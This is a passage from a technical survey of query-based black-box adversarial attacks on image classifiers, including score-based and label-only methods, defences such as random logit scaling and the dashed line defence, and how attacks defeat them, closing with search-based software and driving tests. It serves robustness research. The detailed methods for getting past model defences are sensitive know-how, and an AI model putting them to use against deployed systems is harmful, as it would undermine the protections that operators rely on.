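Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, introduce SimBA, which doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a random direction, such as one colour value of one pixel, and adds a step of 0.2. If the true-class probability falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that also fails, it moves on to another direction. It stops when the predicted class changes.

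The directions are at right angles to one another and SimBA never reuses one, so T accepted steps give a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.2√T, or 4 after 400 steps. The method works because the exact direction does not matter much. In a test on ResNet-50, 73% of random pixel directions lowered the true-class probability with one sign or the other, as did 98% of smooth, low-frequency wave patterns.

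The true-class probability is the simplest objective for this search because it is a single number from the model's output. With this objective, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images, using an average of 1,665 queries and a median of 944. Restricting it to low-frequency patterns lowered the median to 582, but the success rate fell to 97.8% because those patterns could not cause a failure on some images.

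*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses the margin between the scores of the correct class and its strongest rival, and stops when the margin changes sign. With an L∞ budget of ε, the search first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide. At each later step, it picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation there to +ε or −ε in each colour channel, and keeps the change only if it reduces the margin. On an image 224 pixels wide, a first square covering 5% of the pixels has sides of 50 pixels, and later squares shrink on a fixed schedule.

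For targeted searches, *Back in Black* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2021) gives a different objective for Square Attack, which is to lower the cross-entropy of the target class.

Square Attack uses nearly the whole perturbation budget for every candidate and can overwrite earlier squares, whereas SimBA builds up its perturbation in small steps that it cannot undo. The researchers chose squares because convolutional networks process an image in small patches. The search uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. The researchers also prove that a variant of the search approaches a point where a smooth objective is flat, but that point may be a local peak where the model is still right.

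### Query counts then and now

The original papers reported large drops in query counts. Andriushchenko and colleagues, for example, needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on ImageNet than the best earlier L∞ search. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives more recent figures for an undefended ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries.

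| Search and year of test | Task on ImageNet | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 | Untargeted | 88.9% | Up to about 384,000 |
| NES, 2018 | Targeted | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| SimBA, 2019 | Untargeted | 98.6% | 1,665 (average) |
| NES, 2026 | Untargeted | 99.3% | 1,406 (average) |
| Square Attack, 2026 | Untargeted | 100% | 74 (average) |

Only the two 2026 rows use the same network, task and budget. There, Square Attack needed about one nineteenth as many queries as NES. The two methods propose changes in very different ways, so the gap does not show how much the objective contributed.

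*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, BlackboxBench, that ranks Square Attack as the strongest score-based search. In the paper's own tests, Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image reduced the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 to 1.6% and that of a more recent network, MaxViT-T, to 15.1%.

### Rounded and truncated scores

Rounding makes a continuous score change in steps. A probability rounded to two decimal places has 101 possible values, compared with two for the binary error signal. The search can still detect a fall from 0.90 to 0.88, but not one from 0.9000 to 0.8996, because both of those scores round to 0.90.

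Rounding should affect gradient estimates most, because they depend on tiny differences. ZOO's two test images differ by only 0.0002 in one pixel value, so their rounded probabilities are usually identical and the estimated slope of the probability is zero. If a rounding boundary falls between them, the rounded probabilities differ by 0.01 and the estimate jumps to 0.01 / 0.0002, or 50. Even at ordinary computer precision, Chen and colleagues found that some estimated gradients vanished on MNIST when they used one method of keeping pixels within their limits.

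Searches with larger steps should cope better with rounding, since a large step is more likely to change the rounded score. They can still stall when the model is very confident. If the correct class rounds to 1.00 and every other class to 0.00, small improvements leave the score unchanged, and Square Attack discards any change that does not improve the score.

Truncation hides the scores of all but the top few classes, and its effect depends on the objective. In an untargeted search, the correct class ranks first until the model makes an error, so SimBA can run unchanged even if the service returns only the top class and its probability. A margin search also needs the second class's score.

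A targeted search is harder because the target's probability is normally hidden at the start. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a photograph of the target class and alternate between two steps. One moves the image towards the original while keeping the target among the visible classes, and the other uses NES to raise the target's probability. With only the top class and its probability visible, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time and took a median of 49,624 queries, about 4.3 times as many as with full scores.

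Both kinds of search have worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a short list of labels with scores. Ilyas and colleagues made the service label a picture of skiers as "dog". Guo and colleagues tried to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images, using the highest remaining score among those labels as the objective. They succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries.

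### Random logit scaling

A service can also distort its scores on purpose. At every query, Dashtbani and colleagues multiply all the logits by a new random number drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 10 or from 0.5 to 1,000. The multiplier is positive, so the model's answers never change.

The distortion hides small improvements. In the example above, the correct class's logit leads its rival's by 2.71 in the original image and by 2.40 after change A. If the random multiplier is 5 for the first query and 8 for the second, the reported leads are 13.5 and 19.2, so the improved image looks worse. With multipliers between 0.5 and 10, the improved image looks better in only about 56% of single comparisons.

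A low multiplier can also stall the search. If the multiplier drawn for the original image is 0.5, the reported lead is 1.35. The improved image can beat that only if its own multiplier is below about 0.565, and the chance of that is less than 1%.

On the ImageNet network, the wider range of multipliers cut the success rate of NES from 99.3% to 56.9% and that of Square Attack from 100% to 48.5%. On a CIFAR-10 network, raising the query limit from 1,000 to 10,000 increased Square Attack's success rate only from 44.5% to 46.2%. Dashtbani and colleagues take this as a sign of "genuine robustness" and not just a delay.

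The plateau shows that the search is stuck, but the failures are still there. Without the defence, Square Attack found an error for every ImageNet image in the test. Those altered images still fool the defended network, because scaling doesn't change its predicted labels. True robust accuracy on these images is therefore zero with or without the defence. Dashtbani and colleagues themselves note that the defence does little against searches that use only the label.

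Averaging repeated queries recovers much of the lost information. On the CIFAR-10 network, with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, Square Attack's success rate rose from about 40% with one query per candidate to 74% with 100 queries per candidate. In the example, averaging 100 reported leads for each image would identify the better image about 95% of the time.

The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) could remove the need for averaging, because multiplying the logits does not change it. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, and the DLR can be computed from these alone. Their adaptive tests used averaging, so it is unknown how well Square Attack would perform with the DLR.

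The distortion also makes confidence scores less reliable for ordinary users. On the CIFAR-10 network, it raised the expected calibration error from 0.027 to between 0.040 and 0.045, and the same image can receive a different confidence each time.

### The dashed line defence

Fixed distortions avoid that inconsistency, but a search can adapt to them. An earlier defence, AAA, reversed the slope of the reported margin over parts of its range, so an attack's improvements looked like setbacks. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it by making Square Attack change direction whenever it stalled, which raised the attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

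Fu and colleagues designed the dashed line defence to mislead a search in both directions. It divides the correct class's lead into blocks of 6 units and each block into strips 0.12 wide. If r is the distance of the true lead above the bottom of its block, the defence reports one of two values, measured from the same point:

- 1.8 + 0.7r in every other strip.
- 1.8 − 0.3r in the strips between them.

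For the original image, the true lead of 2.71 becomes 3.70. After change A, the true lead of 2.40 becomes 1.08, so the search keeps the change. Reducing the true lead further then looks like failure, because 2.30 becomes 1.11 and 2.20 becomes 3.34, both higher than 1.08. The search is stuck unless a single step takes it out of the block.

Fu and colleagues prove that an ordinary search against a randomised version of the defence succeeds at most about 0.05% of the time, even with unlimited queries, if each step changes the lead by less than 0.5 and the starting lead is at least 6. Square Attack still succeeded on 27.7% of images against the fixed version on WideResNet-50, so real steps must often be larger, or starting leads smaller, than the proof assumes.

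They also tried three modified versions of Square Attack. The table gives WideResNet-50's accuracy after each search.

| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Dashed line defence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 72.3% |
| Reverses direction when it stalls | 5.9% | 71.9% |
| Accepts some worse candidates at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing accepts worse candidates often at first and less often later. It was the strongest of the four against the defence but by far the weakest without it. At its starting setting, it accepts about 99% of candidates whose lead is worse by 0.3, so it makes little use of the score. The 60.9% is therefore a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The true figure is at most 1.6%, because the defence leaves the model's answers unchanged, so failures found without it are still failures with it.

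An attacker can tell which of the two formulas produced a reported lead, although Fu and colleagues argue otherwise, because the first always gives at least 1.8 above the bottom of the block and the second never gives more than that. Anyone who knows the block length and the constant 0.3 can therefore calculate the true lead. A reported lead of 3.70 comes from the first formula, so the true lead is (3.70 − 1.8) / 0.7, or 2.71. A reported lead of 1.08 comes from the second, so the true lead is (1.8 − 1.08) / 0.3, or 2.40. With the true leads, Square Attack can run as it does on the undefended model.

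## Searching with right-or-wrong answers only

Distorted scores still contain information, so an operator may go further and return only the model's final answer. A label-only search must then rely on the binary error signal. It usually needs more queries than a good score-based search, though by 2026 the difference had become small on some standard tests.

### How much one answer tells

A right-or-wrong answer gives the tester one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and almost none if the tester can predict it. The tester can nearly always predict the answer for inputs well inside the region where the model is right.

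A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. The tester moves the image a fixed distance in a random direction and runs the model. If the nearest decision boundary is flat, this probe crosses it only when the component of the move perpendicular to the boundary is longer than the image's distance from it. A random move spreads its length over all 3,072 dimensions, so its component along any one direction is typically about 1/√3072, or 1.8%, of its length. Over many probes, the component nearly follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation.

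If the boundary is a tenth of the probe's length away, the probe reaches it only if its component toward the boundary is at least 10% of its length. That is 5.5 standard deviations, which happens about once in seventy million tries.

| Distance to the boundary, as a share of the probe length | Chance that a random probe crosses it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 29% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 5% | about 1 in 360 |
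| 10% | about 1 in 70 million |

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses a general inequality for the same effect. With these numbers, the inequality puts the chance at no more than about one in 13 million, a looser but consistent bound.

When one of the two outcomes has a probability of one in seventy million, a right-or-wrong answer carries less than a millionth of a bit of information on average. A score-based search gets information from every one of these probes, because about half of them raise the margin and the score shows which ones.

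Longer probes cross more often, but the noise soon becomes too strong. For a 16% chance of crossing, a probe must be 55 times as long as the distance to the boundary. If the boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.2, that means changing each pixel value by about 51 of its 256 levels. Label-only methods therefore usually start from an input the model already gets wrong and work back towards the original image. Most of their queries then fall near the boundary, where the tester cannot predict the answer.

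### Starting from a failure

When the search starts from a failure, its objective changes to finding the input closest to the original among those the model gets wrong. Distance is continuous, and the tester can compute it without running the model. The binary error signal only determines which candidates the search may keep.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge's Boundary Attack was one of the earliest methods of this kind. To find a starting image for an untargeted search, the tester can blend the original image with more and more random noise until the answer changes. A targeted search starts from a photograph of the target class. At each step, the method proposes a random move that brings the image closer to the original and keeps the move only if the answer is still wrong.

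Chen and colleagues identify rejected moves as one source of Boundary Attack's high query count. A rejected move shows that the boundary lies between two known points, but the method discards that information.

### How HopSkipJump uses both answers

HopSkipJump, the method that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright propose, learns from right and wrong answers alike. Each round has three stages.

1. Find the boundary by bisection. On the straight line between the original image and a misclassified one, the search tests the midpoint and keeps the half whose two ends have different answers.
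2. Estimate the direction of the wrong region from random probes around the boundary point.
3. Take a step in that direction, halving the step until the answer there is wrong, and start the next round from the new point.

Binary answers work best in bisection, since every query halves the remaining interval. With L2 distances on CIFAR-10, the search stops when the interval is about 1/170,000 of the line, which takes 18 queries. For an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 49 times as many pixel values, the search takes only 26 queries.

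The second stage uses the formula

estimate = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) u_b

where x is the boundary point, each u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is the probe length and B is the number of probes. The label φ is +1 if the model's answer is wrong and −1 if it is right. A probe into the wrong region therefore counts as it is, and a probe into the right region counts in reverse. The components that run along the boundary tend to cancel, while the components at right angles to it add up. The average points along the boundary's normal (the direction at right angles to it) into the wrong region. At the boundary, this is also the direction of the gradient of the probability margin.

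The search scales its probe length, δ, to the accuracy of the bisection. On CIFAR-10, δ is 1/3,072 of the distance between the original image and the misclassified one. This makes δ about 55 times the largest possible bisection error. The boundary is therefore at most 1.8% of a probe length away, so by the flat-boundary calculation, at least 16% of the probes land on the other side.

If most probes still get the same answer, the search subtracts the average label from each one. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are wrong (labeled +1) and 20 are right (labeled −1), the average is 0.6, so the labels become 0.4 and −1.6. The rarer answers, which carry more information, now count for more. Chen and colleagues prove that this reduces the variance of the estimate when the answers are uneven enough.

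### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem concerns the direction of the estimate. Let S be the margin, d the number of dimensions and L a limit on how fast the gradient of S changes near the boundary point. Then the expected estimate and the true gradient satisfy

cosine of the angle between them ≥ 1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

As the probe length δ shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches 1, so the direction of the expected estimate approaches that of the gradient. Binary answers can therefore recover the direction of a continuous gradient, but not its length. The theorem assumes that x lies exactly on the boundary and applies to the average over infinitely many probes.

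For a finite number of probes n, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derive an approximation. At the boundary of a model with fixed answers, it becomes

expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/2n)

HopSkipJump uses 100√t probes in round t, starting with 100. On CIFAR-10, 100 probes give a cosine of about 0.14, 1,000 give 0.41, and about 20,000 are needed to reach 0.9. A cosine of 0.14 is a poor estimate, 82 degrees off, but a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.018, so the search still makes progress over many steps.

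A second theorem has stricter conditions, assuming two classes, a smooth margin and access to the true gradient. Under these conditions, the search converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at right angles. The nearest failure is at such a point, but so are other local minima of the distance. Chen and colleagues suggest that targeted searches may get trapped in a poor local minimum because they start from an arbitrary photograph of the target class.

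### Distance along a ray

OPT, another early method, turns labels into a continuous number in a different way. It picks a direction θ from the original image x and asks how far the image must move that way before the answer becomes wrong. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, write this as

f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model misclassifies x + λθ/‖θ‖

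The search then minimises f over all directions. Every query still returns only right or wrong, but bisection along the ray turns a series of answers into a distance. If the boundary is flat and 1 unit away, a ray at 60 degrees to the shortest path reaches it after 2.00 units and a ray at 59 degrees after 1.94. A small improvement in direction shows up as a small fall in f, even though neither ray is anywhere near the shortest path. (A ray that meets no failure has an infinite distance, and bisection may miss the first crossing if the ray crosses the boundary several times.)

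OPT estimates the slope of f by nudging θ in random directions and measuring the distance again after each nudge. This takes many queries because each measurement needs a new bisection. At 15 queries per bisection, 200 nudges take 3,000.

Sign-OPT reduces that to one query per nudge. It turns the ray slightly and tests the image at the old distance. A right answer means the boundary is farther away along the new ray, and a wrong answer means it is closer. The search gives the nudge a plus sign if the boundary is farther and a minus sign if it is closer, adds up the signed nudges, and turns the ray the opposite way, towards shorter distances. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 200 as the typical number of nudges. Like HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT does not measure the size of each slope and instead averages many signs that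 take one query each.

### The first query budgets

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and OPT, using the public code and suggested settings for both. The table gives the median L2 distance of the failures found in untargeted tests on two residual networks.

| Dataset and search | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
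| CIFAR-10, OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On both datasets, HopSkipJump found closer failures after 5,000 queries than the other two did after 20,000. With L∞ distances on CIFAR-10, about 70% of its failures were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that.

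Targeted searches were much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95 for targeted searches and 0.84 for untargeted ones.

The paper also compares these distances with those of gradient searches. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack reached an average distance of 0.33, and targeted HopSkipJump reached a similar distance with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the gradient attack's average distance was 0.96. Untargeted HopSkipJump matched this after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, though its task was easier. The targeted version's distance was still larger after 25,000 queries.

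### Momentum, coarser changes and substitute models

Recent ray searches need fewer queries, mostly because they use information beyond the target model's answers. Xu and colleagues first tried to get more from the answers themselves. Their method, ARS-OPT, accumulates momentum from earlier gradient estimates and estimates the next gradient at a point ahead of the current direction. For an idealised version, they prove that the expected gap to the best distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T steps, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that f is smooth and convex, which deep networks do not guarantee.

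They also tested two additions. One restricts the random nudges to coarse patterns with 56 by 56 cells per colour channel. The other, PARS-OPT, uses substitute models to guide its search. These are other networks whose gradients the tester can compute. The table gives the mean L2 distance in untargeted tests on 1,000 ImageNet images. The 2019 figures are medians on a different network, so the two tables are not comparable.

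| Search | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 2,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT, coarse patterns | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT, one substitute | 14.02 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 5.01 |
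| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone had mixed results. On the Swin Transformer it cut the final distance by 27% relative to Sign-OPT, but on Inception-v4 it did slightly worse from 4,000 queries onwards.

Coarse patterns helped much more, as expected from the geometry. An Inception-v4 input has 268,203 pixel values, and the coarse patterns have 9,408. With 200 signed directions, the approximation for HopSkipJump's probes gives an expected cosine of about 0.02 in the full space and 0.12 within the smaller one. Restricting the search can also hurt, because the nearest failure may need finer detail. When two substitutes already supplied a good direction, adding the coarse patterns raised the distance after 2,000 queries on Inception-v4 from 9.91 to 20.52.

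A substitute model supplies the continuous objective that the service doesn't expose. PARS-OPT bisects along the current ray to find the substitute's decision boundary, then computes the gradient of the substitute's margin there. This gradient is proportional to the gradient of the substitute's distance function. The search then queries the target model to measure how much the target's distance changes in that direction, so an inaccurate gradient wastes queries but does not produce a false failure.

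The quality of the hint depends on the substitute. For the Swin Transformer, adding ConViT, another transformer, as a second substitute alongside the convolutional ResNet-50 cut the distance after 2,000 queries from 29.26 to 12.73. In targeted searches, the advantage of using a substitute had disappeared by 20,000 queries, when ARS-OPT with coarse patterns and no substitute had the lowest mean distance on both networks.

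### Searching the corners of the budget

With an L∞ budget, a search can ignore most directions. RayS considers only perturbations that move each pixel value up or down by the same amount, which are the corners of the allowed region. It starts by moving all the values up, then flips the sign of one block of pixels at a time, keeping a flip if the boundary gets closer, and repeats this with smaller blocks. A later method, ADBA, compares two flips directly to avoid a full bisection for each.

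Liu and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the gradient, that RayS moves towards the sign pattern of the loss gradient, which the fast gradient sign method computes directly using full access to the model. The search does not have to recover every sign. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the right signs for the largest 20% to 30% of gradient entries were enough to fool a model more than 70% of the time.

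Their method, DPAttack, changes the starting point and the blocks. It measures how strongly coarse and fine patterns vary in the original image, then generates a random perturbation with the same mix, without using any queries. In their tests, the boundary was at an average L∞ distance of 0.078 along such a direction, compared with 0.518 along the direction RayS starts from. DPAttack then flips whole runs of pixels with the same sign, which keeps the pattern intact. The table shows success rates on ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images and a budget of 0.05.

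| Search | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | Average queries used, with a limit of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% | 522 |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% | 249 |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 180 |

Liu and colleagues' results for HopSkipJump look doubtful. In their test, it succeeded on about 21% of images whether it had 1,000 or 5,000 queries. In the 2019 test, also on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so more than half the images were well within a budget of 0.05. The starting points or settings probably differed. The comparison between RayS and ADBA is easier to trust because both eventually succeeded on every image.

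### The price of losing the scores

A fair comparison between score-based and label-only searches needs the same model, images, perturbation budget and query limit. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provides such a setting and covers 16 score-based and 13 label-only searches. Its main comparison uses an ImageNet ResNet-50, 1,000 images, and perturbation budgets of 0.03 for L∞ and 3 for L2. Each search may use up to 10,000 queries per image for untargeted tests and 100,000 for targeted ones.

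The strongest score-based search, MCG, and the strongest label-only search, CISA, both used substitute models. Among random searches, Square Attack was the best score-based method and RayS the best label-only one. A substitute therefore helps even when the service returns full scores.

But the two groups have different goals. A score-based search starts from a right answer, looks for any error within the budget, and stops when it finds one. A typical label-only search starts from an error outside the budget and makes the change as small as it can. If the budget is 0.03 and a label-only search ends at 0.031, the benchmark records a failed attack, even though the search found an error just outside the budget. A score-based search that succeeds at 0.03 does not show whether 0.01 would have been enough.

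One label-only run gives a distance, and so an upper bound on the model's resistance at every perturbation budget, whereas score-based searches need a new run for each budget. Zheng and colleagues ran Square Attack at different budgets, and its success rate rose from 31% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255. When they varied the number of queries, they plotted success rates for the score-based searches but perturbation sizes for the label-only ones, so the two sets of curves can't be compared directly.

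Two separate 2026 studies allow an estimate of how many more queries a search needs when it sees only right-or-wrong answers. Both tested untargeted searches on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and an L∞ budget of 0.05. Square Attack, which uses confidence scores, averaged 74 queries in Dashtbani and colleagues' test. DPAttack averaged 180 queries, about 2.4 times as many, while ADBA needed 3.4 times as many and RayS 7 times as many. These ratios are approximate because the studies used different images and code.

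An inefficient search that uses scores can still need more queries than a search that uses only labels. In Dashtbani and colleagues' test, the score-based method NES averaged 1,406 queries, more than any of the three label-only searches.

Some images were hard for every method in the benchmark, whether or not the method used scores. Zheng and colleagues mapped the decision boundaries around these images and found that they lay farther from the boundary than the easy ones.

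### What distorted scores cannot hide

Rescaling the logits does not affect a label-only search, because the labels stay the same. With the same random draws, the search takes exactly the same steps before and after rescaling. The huge logits of the neural level sets model therefore pose no special difficulty, and neither do scores that a service distorts without changing the labels.

*BlackboxBench* includes one such distortion, AAA, which sharply reduced the success of score-based searches within a small number of queries. Zheng and colleagues left it out of their label-only tests because it changes only the scores.

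Like Square Attack, a label-only search can reveal misleading gradients. Chen and colleagues recommend one such search, HopSkipJump, as a simple first step in testing a new defence. If it does worse than a gradient search, that proves little, because it may have run out of queries.

Defences that change the model itself affect label-only searches. On adversarially trained ImageNet networks and networks with random noise added to the input, OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image in the benchmark, but two random searches, SFA and RayS, succeeded more than 70% of the time.

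### When the same input gets different answers

Random noise in a model weakens a search that uses only right-or-wrong answers because, unlike distorted scores, it can change the label itself. The same image may get a right answer on one query and a wrong one on the next when a defence adds noise to the input or crops it at random, or when a service switches between several models.

Wrong replies harm bisection most, because an early one makes the search permanently discard the half of the line that contains the boundary. On MNIST, HopSkipJump's bisection takes about 15 queries. If each reply has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong reply is 54%.

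Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured how much randomly changing a share of the labels harms the search on MNIST. They compared HopSkipJump, a version of it that makes each query three times and takes the majority answer, and their own method, PopSkipJump. The table gives the median L2 distance to the boundary, divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

| Share of labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
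|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

When 5% of the answers were changed, HopSkipJump's perturbations became almost four times as large. Sending each query three times helped, but this took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still did worse than PopSkipJump when 10% of the answers were changed.

PopSkipJump replaces bisection with a search that expects some false replies. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line from the misclassified image to the original:

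p(x) = η + (1 − 2η) · σ(s(x − z))

Here z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve, η is the share of false replies far from the boundary, and σ is the S-shaped function. The search keeps a probability for each combination of values of z, s and η. It queries the point that should most reduce its uncertainty about these values, updates the probabilities and repeats. It stops when further queries on the line would outnumber the queries they save in the next stage.

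The next stage, averaging signed probes, tolerates noise fairly well. If each label is wrong with probability η, the search needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many probes for the same accuracy, which is 1.23 times as many at 5% noise and 1.56 times at 10%. PopSkipJump sets the number of probes using its estimates of the noise.

PopSkipJump also uses much longer probes than HopSkipJump. When a model's answers change gradually from mostly right to mostly wrong, two points very close to the boundary both have nearly even odds of a right answer, so comparing them reveals little. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's probes are 1/3,072 of the distance to the original image, and PopSkipJump's are more than half of it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the longer probes made little difference to the results on models with fixed answers.

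When a model's answers to the same input can vary, the definition of failure also changes. The boundary becomes the set of inputs where the correct class and a wrong class are equally likely, so a single wrong answer does not show that an input lies beyond it. To score the searches fairly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used full access to the models to find the boundary along the final direction.

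PopSkipJump was tested on several published defences that rely on randomness, including random cropping, added noise and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. After the same number of rounds, it found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJump found on the undefended model. The defences therefore added almost no robustness, but they increased the number of queries needed, and at high noise levels one search could take a million. Zheng and colleagues also found that random input noise mainly increased the number of queries, whereas adversarial training reduced the success rate.

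## Near-misses as guidance in software and driving tests

Testing ordinary software presents the same problem as a label-only search. Suppose a program runs a piece of code only if x == 1000. A search that uses only whether the condition was true can't distinguish x = 5 from x = 999, because both give "false". If x is a 32-bit integer, a random guess is right about once in 4.3 billion tries. The distance |x − 1000| is 995 for x = 5 and 1 for x = 999, so the search can approach 1000 by reducing that distance.

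### Branch distance and the flag problem

At each condition, a program takes one of two branches. Test generators often try to run every branch at least once, because a test cannot reveal a bug in code it never runs. Their usual objective is the branch distance, which measures how far the values in a condition are from making the program take the branch that the tests have not yet run.

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Recovering Fitness Gradients for Interprocedural Boolean Flags in Search-Based Testing*, give the example of a condition that is true when |a + b| is 123. A test with a = −3 and b = 0 has a branch distance of 120. A test with a = −100 and b = −23 has a distance of 0, so the program takes the branch. Because the distance is 0 only when the test succeeds, the search can use it both as a guide and as a stopping condition.

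The slope disappears when a program stores the result of a comparison before using it. Another of Lin and colleagues' examples computes y = (a > b and a < b + 10) on one line and later checks whether y is true. The branch distance then depends only on y, so it is 1 whether a misses the range by one or by a million. Testers call this the flag problem, because a true-or-false variable such as y is called a flag.

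In *Testability transformation*, Harman, Hu and colleagues (2004) proposed rewriting the program to help the search. In this example, the rewritten version would check a > b and a < b + 10 directly, which restores the distance. The inputs the search finds then serve as tests of the original program.

Rewriting is much harder when the flag comes from another method (a named block of code that the program calls). Lin and colleagues found such flags in 11.8% of the 78,973 methods with branches in 150 open-source Java projects. In one case, a method accepts only values below 10,000 in size. In a search for a value that the method rejects, 999 is closer than 99, but the method returns the same flag for both.

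Their tool, Evoif, records the comparisons inside the called method as the program runs and combines their distances into one number, without changing the program's logic. Lin and colleagues built Evoif on EvoSuite, an established Java test generator, and compared the two on 807 methods with this problem. Each tool had 100 seconds per method and ten runs. Evoif covered 51.1% of branches on average and EvoSuite 47.9%. Evoif did better on 255 methods and worse on 50.

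The gain looks small partly because the average includes 193 methods on which neither tool covered anything, since EvoSuite could not construct the objects that the code needed. Without those methods, the averages are about 67% and 63%. EvoSuite also already repairs some flags, for example by replacing a check that two strings are equal with a count of the edits needed to turn one into the other. The comparison therefore measures only the value of restoring the slope for the remaining flags.

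Restoring the slope also takes time. Evoif completed an average of 499 rounds of search in 100 seconds, while EvoSuite completed 681. On one method where Evoif had done worse, it matched EvoSuite when both tools had 200 seconds and did better when they had 250. Some flags are also so easy to satisfy by chance that a slope doesn't help.

### Distances for driving tests

A driving test puts a simulated car through a scenario and records signals such as its speed and position at every moment. The requirement might be that the car always stays more than 2 metres from a pedestrian. A pass-or-fail check of this requirement is a binary error signal. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about signals over time, also has a quantitative version, which gives each run a number called its robustness. A few rules define it:

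- For "distance > 2", the value at each moment is the distance minus 2.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the run, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.

Robustness is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. If a car must stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian, and its closest approaches in three runs are 12, 2.3 and 1.5 metres, the robustness values are 10, 0.3 and −0.5. A pass-or-fail check separates only the third run from the others. A search that lowers robustness also prefers the second run, a near-miss, to the first, and can look for a failure among small variations of it.

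The rule for "and" makes the result depend on units. Suppose the car must also stay below 120 km/h, and in one run its top speed is 110 km/h and its closest approach is 6 metres. The speed margin is 10 and the distance margin is 4, so distance guides the search. If speed is measured in metres per second, its margin is 2.8, so speed guides the search instead. Testers can reduce this effect by dividing each margin by the signal's typical range.

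Even with a single requirement, a distance can rank runs badly. When one car follows another, two natural choices are the gap between them and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The figures below are for the most dangerous moment in each of three invented runs.

| Run | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 40 m | 5 m/s | 8 s |
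| Late braking on a motorway | 10 m | 20 m/s | 0.5 s |
| Slow traffic jam | 1.5 m | 0.1 m/s | 15 s |

A search that minimises the gap would select the traffic jam and then generate more traffic jams, where the cars are close but in little danger. Minimising time to collision would instead lead the search to select the late braking.

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) scores lane keeping by the smallest value of w/2 − d during the run, where w is the width of the lane and d is the car's distance from the lane's centre. This is the robustness of the requirement that the car always stays within half a lane's width of the centre. In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays at most 0.3 metres from the centre scores 1.7, one that strays 1.9 metres scores 0.1, and one that strays 2.2 metres scores −0.2. The measure treats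 the car as a point at its centre of mass, so a car 1.8 metres wide already has its side on the line when the score is 0.9.

### Adaptive stress testing

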